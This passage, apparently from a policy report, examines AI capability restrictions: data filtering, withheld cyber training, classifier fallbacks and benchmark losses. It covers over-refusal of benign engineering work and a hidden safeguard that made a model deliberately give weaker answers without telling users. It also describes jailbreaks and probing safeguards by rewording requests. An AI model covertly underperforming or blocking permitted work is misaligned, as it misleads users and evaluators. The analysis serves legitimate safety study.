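The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. This weakens the safeguard, but it also lets an honest user supply a missing fact by pasting in the manual. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

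A team at Anthropic got a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model whose size they give only as "medium". Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

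$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33.$$

The filtered model did not do significantly worse on MMLU, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code, though the mathematics results were noisy. The code test is the closest any of these experiments comes to engineering, but it measured how well the model predicted code, not whether it could write a working program. Text about nerve agents has little to do with code in any case. The unfiltered model also knew little of the dangerous material, so there was not much to remove.

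Chen and colleagues also found that good filters are hard to tell from bad ones in advance. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real text, dangerous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep more harmless text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent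 computing power by a factor of about 30.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects. As with unlearning, filtering hurt performance in the subject closest to the removed material, but the loss was much smaller than the one RMU caused in computer security.

When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered models medical questions, many of the answers were gibberish, but some were fluent and false. One model listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. The remedy is to train the model to decline questions in the missing subject, and the model trained with medical tokens removed learned to do this better than the unfiltered model. But models trained on filtered text had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily get them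 to answer questions about one and decline the other.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dangerous knowledge in the model but restricting access to it. The model learns to use the knowledge only when the developer's system has inserted a marker, and to refuse otherwise. Approved engineers would lose nothing, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where anyone who bypasses the restriction could use it.

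None of these teams filtered out text about cyberattacks, and there is reason to expect worse results if they did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. An attacker needs some facts of this kind, but much of what an attacker needs is ordinary skill in reading code, debugging and reasoning about memory. A keyword filter strict enough to remove the attack techniques would probably also discard bug reports, patch notes and manuals on safe programming.

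### Withholding practice

After pretraining, developers train a model further by having it attempt tasks, such as fixing a bug, and reinforcing whatever led to success. They can leave attack exercises out of this stage. A model trained this way may have read about buffer overflows (faults that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory), but it has had no practice exploiting them.

Anthropic took a more active approach with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them while sparing its other abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model better than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same on security. The experiments may have worked, or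 the general improvements in that version may not have helped with security. Determining which would require a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiments.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8.

### Finding a fault and exploiting it

Finding a vulnerability means showing that a program has a fault an attacker might use, and exploiting it means using the fault to take control of the program. Anthropic measures both with a test named after OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The test covers about 830 entry points (places where a tester can feed input to a program) in 228 projects. The model gets one entry point in a fully patched program, with no hint about where a fault might be.

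A crash that involves a memory fault scores 0.2. Models score higher if they gain more control over the program's memory, and the top score of 1.0 requires a control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program does next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the safety document released with the model in July, reports that Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the entry points and Mythos 5 on 80%. This means they found faults at roughly 659 and 664 entry points, respectively. Opus 5 achieved 4 hijacks and Mythos 5 achieved 13, so even Mythos 5 hijacked fewer than 2% of its targets. Some of the gap in hijacks could be luck, because the counts are so small. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still occur about one time in 20.

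Three other tests give firmer evidence. In one, the model received known crashes in Firefox 147 and had to build a working exploit from them, in 250 attempts. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and supplies both the faulty version and the patch. CyScenarioBench simulates whole attacks with many steps. Anthropic ran all three with the safeguards off, so the scores reflect the models' training and not their classifiers.

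| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, entry points with a fault found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, control-flow hijacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

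This is the strongest evidence against the critics' first premise, that deliberate degradation makes legitimate engineering work less reliable. Anthropic withheld practice in a dangerous field, yet Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at general programming and found faults at twice as many entry points. Measured against the older model, the loss $O-G$ on OSS-Fuzz is $38.5-79.4$, or about −41 points, which is a large gain. The skills Opus 5 lacked were mostly ones that attackers need more than defenders do.

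It is less certain that withholding practice caused the split. The unguarded baseline, $U$, would be an Opus 5 that had practised security, but the comparison here is with Mythos 5, a different model that is stronger overall. Exploiting bugs is harder than finding them, and a weaker model would probably fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks whatever its training. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it only "in part" to the missing training.

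Models trained this way have not always kept the defender's skill of finding faults. Opus 4.8, which was also trained without this practice, found faults at 38.5% of the entry points, while Mythos Preview, the strongest Claude model at the time, found them at 76.7%. In May, a defender using Opus 4.8 was far behind at both finding and exploiting faults. By July, defenders had caught up at finding faults but not at exploiting them.

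### Engineers who need a working exploit

Engineers usually check a patch by running the new version on the input that crashed the old one. This requires only a crash, not a full exploit, so withholding practice at writing exploits should do little harm here. CyberGym tests a similar skill by giving the model a general description of a known vulnerability and asking it to reproduce the vulnerability, in 1,507 cases from real open-source projects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model succeeded on the first try in 78.8% of cases and Mythos Preview in 83.1%.

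Some checks require an exploit. An engineer may have to prove that a bug is dangerous before anyone will schedule the repair, or find out whether a second layer of defence would stop a real attack. Opus 5 is worse at this work than Mythos 5, but how much worse depends on what the engineer already knows. On OSS-Fuzz, where the models had no hints, Opus 5 produced 31% as many hijacks as Mythos 5. It produced 59% as many complete exploits on Firefox, where the models started from known crashes, and 75% as many on ExploitBench, where they also had the patch. ExploitBench is the closest of the three to confirming a fix, so the loss is smallest in the work where it would matter most to the engineer.

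Extra attempts could make up some of the difference. If attempts on the Firefox test were independent, three tries with Opus 5 would produce at least one working exploit about 89% of the time, roughly the same as one try with Mythos 5. But models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard cases, so three tries would probably succeed less often than that. Attackers can retry too, and once a patch is public they have the same information as the engineer.

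For most customers, the classifiers matter far more than the omitted training. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym vulnerabilities without its safeguards and 1.0% with them. The classifiers on Opus 5 block exploit writing unless Anthropic has approved the user.

### Whether the code is less secure

A model that has never practised attacks might also write code that is easier to attack. A programmer who has exploited a buffer overflow knows why the length check matters, and a model could learn similar lessons from practice. If so, withholding that practice would do harm in ordinary programming, where nobody is thinking about security and no classifier is involved.

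Nobody has published a measurement of this. In the "secure and defensive coding" section of the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic measured how often the classifiers block such work, not how secure the resulting code is. The tests of finding and exploiting faults do not answer the question either, because a model can be good at finding faults in other people's programs when told to look and still put the same faults into its own.

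The indirect evidence is mixed. The 27 backdoors and disabled protections that espeed listed came from Opus 4.8, one of the models that got no security practice. But there is no comparable count for a model that did get it, and espeed thought that Fable 5 might make the same mistakes. In its own tests, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. One early customer called Opus 5 "the stronger hazard spotter on subtle, codebase-specific issues", though Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

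A developer could test whether leaving out security exercises makes a model's code less secure by training two copies, one with the exercises and one without. Both would write ordinary software, such as login pages and file parsers, and the developer would count the vulnerabilities. Until a developer runs this test, the evidence against the first premise covers finding faults and general programming, but not whether the code is secure.

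### How the skill comes back

Withholding practice delays a skill more than it prevents it. Anthropic did not optimise Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 for security work, and they produced 0, 2 and 99 complete exploits respectively on ExploitBench. Anthropic attributes whatever security skill Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have to their general abilities. A model that gets better at reading code, planning and correcting its own mistakes also gets better at attacking software. The news site The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same trend across the industry, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in the institute's attack tests.

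The institute's own tests of Opus 5 suggest a smaller lag for attackers than Anthropic's tests do. An early version took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged its attack skills similar to those of Mythos 5. The institute's simulations contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can exploit those weaknesses without inventing a new exploit, so a model that is mediocre at writing exploits can still break in. The simulations had no human defenders, and Opus 5 did not complete the two harder ones, one of which was an industrial control system.

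The gap in Anthropic's own tests lasted about two months. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, equalled or beat Mythos 5.1, an updated Mythos, on every security test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model. Either Anthropic had given up the policy and included security exercises in training, or it had left them out again and general progress had made up for all of the missing practice. In both cases, it could no longer rely on a lack of skill to hold attackers back, and it temporarily widened the safety margin on the model's classifiers.

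## Handing flagged requests to a weaker model

Once a model has learned to attack software, its developer can only control who uses the skill and for what. Anthropic does this for its Fable models mainly with classifiers, and sends many flagged requests to an older Opus model. The effect of this fallback is easier to measure than the effect of missing training, because Anthropic publishes some scores for the same model with and without its safeguards. Scores barely drop in ordinary bug-fixing. They appear to drop much more in debugging and running live services, though the classifiers may also be flagging the harder tasks there.

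### From flag to fallback

Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5 in two stages. A probe first reads the model's activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway as it processes the text. The probe therefore adds little computation, so Anthropic can run it on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

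Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifier on forbidden exchanges, then on new attacks generated by its automated testers. The company favoured examples of long autonomous tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible. Engineers also give coding agents long tasks, so their work may resemble the training examples more than a quick question does.

When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps switch to an Opus model. The API instead returns a refusal with a code for the type of risk, unless the customer has set up a fallback.

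The flag may come late in a task. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. With a fallback switched on, the older model, Opus 4.8, would have taken over work that Fable 5 had begun. Opus 4.8 has its own, lighter safeguards, so it may also refuse the request.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. They also block what Anthropic calls "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use work, which includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign work, which covers debugging, secure coding, patching, log analysis and incident response, should go through, so a flag on it is a false positive.

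Some engineers working on dangerous equipment get the weaker model by design. The high-risk category includes security assessments of industrial control systems, even the safety systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. Anthropic expected to block these assessments until it had better ways to identify legitimate users. An engineer who tests such a system before an attacker does will therefore get the weaker model even if the classifier makes no mistake.

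The boundaries are also hard to apply. Anthropic counts reverse engineering of malware as benign, yet the classifiers block the main task in ProgramBench, rebuilding a program from its compiled version and documentation. A company that has lost the source code of an old control program might need to do the same. If Opus 4.8 does take over, the drop in performance is modest, since it passed 79–88% of the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 84–93% for Mythos 5.

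OpenAI similarly sent Codex traffic it considered risky from GPT-5.3-Codex to the more general GPT-5.2. Its current checks also depend on the customer's approval status. Most published comparisons with safeguards on and off are of Anthropic's models.

### The safety margin in practice

The safety margin catches dangerous requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks are weak, and if the developer has blocked a wide band of harmless requests, a weak jailbreak unlocks only those. Anthropic considers the Amazon researchers' bypass a weak jailbreak because it exposed no ability that weaker models lacked.

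Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 because the underlying model was more dangerous and the classifiers were not yet precise. It put coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and planned to improve precision later. At launch, it blocked almost every biology query. Anthropic says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to reach Opus 4.8 over time (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

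Anthropic first widened the margin further. Before restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work" and that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. The change helped to end the government's suspension, but it probably prevented little misuse if Anthropic's description of the bypass is right.

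Even in June, the classifiers flagged work that Anthropic meant to allow. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" triggered them, according to SC Media. Such reports show that false positives occurred, but tests are needed to measure how much harm they did.

### Eighteen points per interrupted attempt

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 coding tasks that a model carries out from a command line. Anthropic ran each model five times on every task, for 445 attempts per model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not its safeguards, scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, about 93 of them, and Opus 4.8 finished those.

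If the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 comes from the interrupted attempts, the loss on each is

$$\frac{88.0-84.3}{0.209}\approx 17.7\text{ points}.$$

This is more than three times the overall gap of 5.3 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If the classifiers had picked attempts at random, giving those attempts to Opus 4.8 should have lowered the score by about $0.209\times5.3$, or 1.1 points, instead of 3.7.

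One explanation is that the classifiers did not pick at random. They look for security work, where Mythos 5 has its largest lead. If Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 17.7 points on the tasks that trigger them, its lead on the remaining tasks needs to be only

$$\frac{5.3-0.209\times17.7}{0.791}\approx2.0\text{ points}.$$

That is quite plausible. If true, the fallback would deny engineers the stronger model on the tasks where it helps most.

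The handover itself may also do damage. Opus 4.8 has to continue from a plan it did not make, with files half edited and commands already run. It could misread what the stronger model was trying to do, or repeat a step that is safe to do only once. It could also benefit from the stronger model's early work, so the handover might help or harm the work overall.

Then there is chance. Treating the 445 attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

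$$\sqrt{\frac{0.880\times0.120}{445}+\frac{0.843\times0.157}{445}}\approx0.023,$$

or 2.3 points. The 95% range for the true loss then runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 8. Per interrupted attempt, that is anything from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 39. The models faced the same 89 tasks, which complicates the calculation, but 18 points is clearly a rough estimate.

Anthropic could separate the first two explanations by having the older model, Opus 4.8, do the interrupted tasks from the beginning. If it performed as badly as when it took over partway, the choice of tasks would explain the loss. If it performed much better, the handover would explain it, and engineers could avoid some of the harm by restarting flagged tasks with Opus 4.8.

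### Debugging live services

Anthropic added the July classifier to a model that was already in use, so testers could run something close to an experiment. Mercor, a company that produces training data and tests for AI, ran Fable 5 on its APEX-SWE test before and after the change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on integration, which involves building software that connects to other systems, fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. The score on observability, which involves debugging from the logs and measurements a running service produces, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%.

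The percentages fit 300 attempts at each kind of task. If there were that many, a fall of 19 points would almost never happen by chance. Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier, which is reasonable because Anthropic had announced that debugging requests would be flagged more often. Other changes to the service between June and July could also have contributed. A count of the observability tasks that went to Opus 4.8 would help show whether the classifier was responsible.

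Fable 5 still led the APEX-SWE ranking after the change, with 54.8% overall against 45.3% for Opus 4.8. In June its two scores had averaged 65.5%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 had therefore fallen from 20.2 points to 9.5, and an engineer had lost about half of what the stronger model added. Its score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional office work, hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A manager who mainly used the model for reports could easily have missed a loss that an engineer diagnosing an outage would have noticed.

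In September, Vals AI tested the next version, Fable 5.1, on SRE Bench, which covers site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% if every task they helped with counted as a failure.

These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successful tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore completed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and another 32 succeeded with help:

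$$\frac{28}{67}\approx42\%,\qquad \frac{32}{195}\approx16\%.$$

The fallback may explain only part of the 25-point difference, because the two groups contain different tasks. A difficult task usually takes more steps, and each step gives the classifiers another chance to flag something suspicious. Difficult tasks may also involve more commands of the kind an intruder would use. Any model might have done worse on these tasks.

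If the 195 assisted tasks were no harder than the others, Fable 5.1 working alone would have scored about 42% overall, so the fallback lowered the score by 19 points. If Fable 5.1 alone would have completed only the same 32 assisted tasks, the fallback didn't lower the score. The results don't show which is true, but running Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, on the same tasks would.

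Still, the safeguards interfered with three quarters of the tasks in SRE Bench, a test of work that keeps services running. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes incident response and log analysis. If SRE Bench is a fair sample of such work, most of these flags were false positives.

Vals AI found a smaller effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with successes involving fallback models counted and 79.03% without them. The fallback models took part in 23 of 267 attempts, and 16 of those succeeded, about 70%. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 86% of the rest. This comparison has the same weakness as the one on SRE Bench, but the overall loss was small because the classifiers fired much less often.

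### Ordinary programming

The case for the fallback is much stronger in ordinary programming. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems taken from real software projects. On SWE-bench Pro, the harder version, removing the safeguards raised the score only from 80.0% to 80.3%.

With $U$ for the unguarded model, $G$ for the guarded one and $O$ for the older model, the share of the improvement that the user keeps is

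$$\frac{G-O}{U-O}.$$

The table applies this to Anthropic's June figures.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 93% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 97% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |

The safeguards take almost nothing away from a developer working on problems like those in SWE-bench. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, which also uses tasks from real projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3% with its safeguards on, more than twice Opus 4.8's 13.4%. Fable 5 made much legitimate engineering work more reliable than it was with the older model.

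A fallback also does little harm when the older model is nearly as good. Fortuin and Fernandez (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, ran both models on about 940 tasks for Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents. They ran Fable 5 without the fallback, so it refused flagged tasks. It refused 26, and Opus 4.8 completed all of them. Four were defensive security reviews, including a pre-launch check of a web application.

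On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Counting Fable 5's 26 refusals as zeros lowers its average by 2.6 points to about 90.3, which would probably put it behind Opus 4.8. If an engineer had turned on the fallback, which takes one setting, Opus 4.8 would have answered those 26 requests, and the loss would have been around 0.02 points if the usual gap between the models applied.

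This holds even for some security work. In 51 tasks on authentication and security, Opus 4.8 averaged 96.6 and Fable 5 averaged 95.0. The work was fairly routine, so these high scores are weak evidence of how well a model would find the subtle faults that only the strongest models catch. But an engineer who needs a standard login page reviewed has no reason to prefer Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

Agents' Last Exam, the test of long tasks, gives a more mixed result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, partly or completely. On the tasks that Fable 5 kept, Fable 5 passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Opus 4.8's higher pass rate on the diverted tasks means either that those tasks were slightly easier or that Fable 5's early work helped, so the figures don't clearly show that switching models mid-task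 did harm. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a 35% share would give an overall score of about 21%, but the testers reported 22.0%.

### How often engineers meet the fallback

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions would involve no fallback, a figure The Decoder also reported. Testers saw fallbacks far more often in some kinds of work.

| Model and setting | Share affected | What was counted |
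|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, general use | under 5% | sessions |
| Fable 5, Tessl's tasks | 2.8% | tasks |
| Fable 5, Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | about 8% | tasks |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | attempts |
| Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | tasks |
| Fable 5, Frontier-Bench | 42% | calls to the model |
| Opus 5, Frontier-Bench | 5% | calls to the model |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.6% | attempts |
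| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 74.4% | tasks |

These figures can all be right. General use includes requests to rewrite a letter or plan a holiday, which dilute the average just as unrelated exam subjects dilute a loss in computer security. Sessions can also range from a single question to a coding task in which an agent calls the model dozens of times.

The number of calls matters a great deal. If each call has a probability $f$ of a false positive, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one in a task with $n$ calls is

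$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f=0.5\%$, a task with 10 calls has a 5% chance of being interrupted, and one with 50 calls has a 22% chance. These happen to be close to Anthropic's session figure and its Terminal-Bench figure. The formula is only a guide because real flags cluster in certain subjects, but it shows that a filter that rarely interrupts a casual user can interrupt an agent in about a fifth of its tasks.

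Anthropic's standard check for unnecessary refusals misses this. It sends the model harmless single requests on sensitive subjects, and Fable 5 declined 0.01% of them through the API. The check is useful for measuring how the model handles single requests, but it does not resemble long agentic work, such as spending an hour reading server logs.

Using Opus 5 may be another remedy for engineers. It has a narrower safety margin, and on Frontier-Bench its classifiers stopped 5% of calls, compared with 42% for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line test. Opus 5 came out later and may simply be better at these tasks, but a team that chose Fable 5 because it belonged to the stronger class could have ended up with less reliable help.

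### Retuning since June

Anthropic can reduce false positives in three ways. It can raise the threshold for a flag, which also lets through a larger number of dangerous requests. It can train a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones. Or it can decide that a whole class of work it now flags is acceptable.

For the August 2026 biology update, Anthropic mainly improved the classifier's training. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Many of the fallbacks in June and July had evidently prevented no harm. Engineers gained little from the change, since it mostly helped people with medical and educational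 questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 brought a comparable change for cybersecurity on 1 September. Anthropic estimates that its safeguards in this area trigger about 60% less often per session in Claude Code. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sent an Opus model requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

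Independent results fit the 60% figure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of attempts involved a fallback in Anthropic's test of Fable 5, compared with 8.6% in Vals AI's test of Fable 5.1, a drop of 59%. The testers used different settings, so the close match is partly luck. Such averages can also mislead, since three quarters of SRE Bench tasks still involved a fallback after the update.

Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which was released in November. The overall reduction was 55%, which implies that roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. If the two cybersecurity reductions compound, Fable 5.2 blocks cybersecurity requests about $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ times as often as Fable 5 did in the summer, a fall of 84%. In the example task with 50 calls, the chance of an interruption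 drops from 22% to about 4%.

The scores with and without safeguards have also moved closer together, though on different tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a scientific computing test, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point loss is small, but a science test is weak evidence of the loss on work that the cybersecurity classifiers interrupt. Anthropic's cybersecurity results for this generation cover Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2.

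Each remaining interruption may now be more disruptive. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, but in most of Anthropic's apps, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, which dates from May. Anthropic probably still uses the older model for these because newer Opus models are much better at writing exploits. The model that engineers start with has improved, so the gap between it and the fallback has grown.

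The average loss is how often a fallback happens times the gap between the two models. With blocks at 0.16 times their former rate, the gap would have to grow more than sixfold to cancel the improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam, the gap between Opus 4.8 and the strongest model grew from 6.6 points with Mythos 5 to 16.3 with Fable 5.2. That is about 2.5 times as large, so the average loss would still have fallen by about 60%.

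On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Opus 4.8 scored 15.5%, Fable 5 scored 17.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. The gap between Opus 4.8 and the current Fable model grew almost nineteenfold, from 1.9 points to 35.9, and the average loss would have tripled. Neither test measures security engineering, and scores with safeguards on understate what the newer model can do. Still, the results show that the average loss can rise even when fewer requests are blocked.

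Engineers are clearly better off than they were with last year's tools. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 with its safeguards on, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and Fable 5.1 at 32.4%. The first premise of the argument against degradation is that it makes legitimate work less reliable, and the evidence here best supports a narrower version of that claim. In Mercor's test, after one change to the classifiers, the same model did much worse at production debugging than it had a few weeks earlier. Anthropic has since undone much of that change, and rerunning the observability tasks on Fable 5.2 would show how much of the loss remains.

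## Weakening answers without telling the user

A fallback leaves a trace, such as a notice, a label or an error code. Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, also had a safeguard that left none. If a request seemed aimed at building frontier (most advanced) AI models, Fable 5 would still answer under its own name, but less well than it could. Anthropic dropped the secrecy the following evening. The episode was short and directly affected few people, but it brought out the arguments for and against silent degradation. It also raises the question of whether an engineer who got one of these answers could have found out that it was degraded.

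### The June safeguard

Anthropic announced the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card and rewrote the passage two days later. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. The safeguard covered work such as pretraining pipelines, software for spreading a training run across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and gave three examples of how it might work.

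Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, such as by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations as the model runs. This pushes the model towards or away from some behaviour without changing its weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or altered weights, often less than 1% of the total, and the developer can switch these on only for flagged requests.

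Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answer. Some news coverage described the measure as a switch to a weaker model, but Anthropic had ruled that out in the original text. Early prototypes disrupted the model so badly that its reasoning repeatedly failed, and Anthropic saw signs of apparent distress, which it did not find in the version it launched. The launched version was presumably harder for users to notice than the prototypes.

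Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be heavy. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have got weaker answers ($0.03/0.1$). If they sent ten times as many, the share would have been about 3%. Neither estimate shows how much weaker each answer would have been.

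The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included former employees and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the company announced late on Wednesday 10 June that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as already happened with biology and cybersecurity requests. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

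Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a company spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up. This is a reason to restrict the work, but not to hide the restriction from users.

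### Why a developer might prefer silence

Anthropic said, in an explanation Willison reproduced, that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, "with very few false positives".

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Anthropic hid the safeguard to keep its effects small. It reasons that if every flag brought a notice, a rival laboratory seeking help with a training pipeline could try different wordings to disguise its request and learn from a single request whether each one got through. The developer would then have to flag more requests to catch the disguised ones, and more honest users would lose the stronger model. Without a notice, the laboratory has to judge by the quality of the answers and may never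 be sure. The review adds that terms of service and account bans are almost useless against foreign adversaries, who were the main target.

The narrow, hidden safeguard therefore benefited honest users. Most of those whom a broad, visible safeguard would have affected would have kept the full Fable 5 under the hidden one.

### What the user loses

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, which it agreed to do a day later.

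An engineer might ask for code that divides a training run among several hundred chips. The code works but leaves the chips idle a fifth of the time. The engineer can't tell whether this is the best Fable 5 can do or whether the system deliberately weakened the answer. A notice that the answer had been weakened would give the engineer a reason to try another model or ask a colleague. Without one, the team may build on the slow code for months. A similar mistake in chip design could be more expensive, because nobody can rewire a finished chip.

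Secrecy also hides the safeguard's errors. A classifier could mistake software that spreads a weather simulation over many machines for software that spreads a training run over them, because the two look a lot alike. Users can report a false positive only if they know about it. Understanding AI's writer, for example, reported being visibly moved to the weaker model on 10 June after asking Fable 5 "What is protein?", and getting a normal answer to the same question soon afterwards. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives may have been right, but users could not have helped to check it.

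Researchers who test models also worried that a tester who set Fable 5 a series of AI-development tasks would have recorded the guarded success rate $G$ and published it as the model's real ability, $U$. Anyone relying on such a test would have underestimated how fast AI might speed up its own development.

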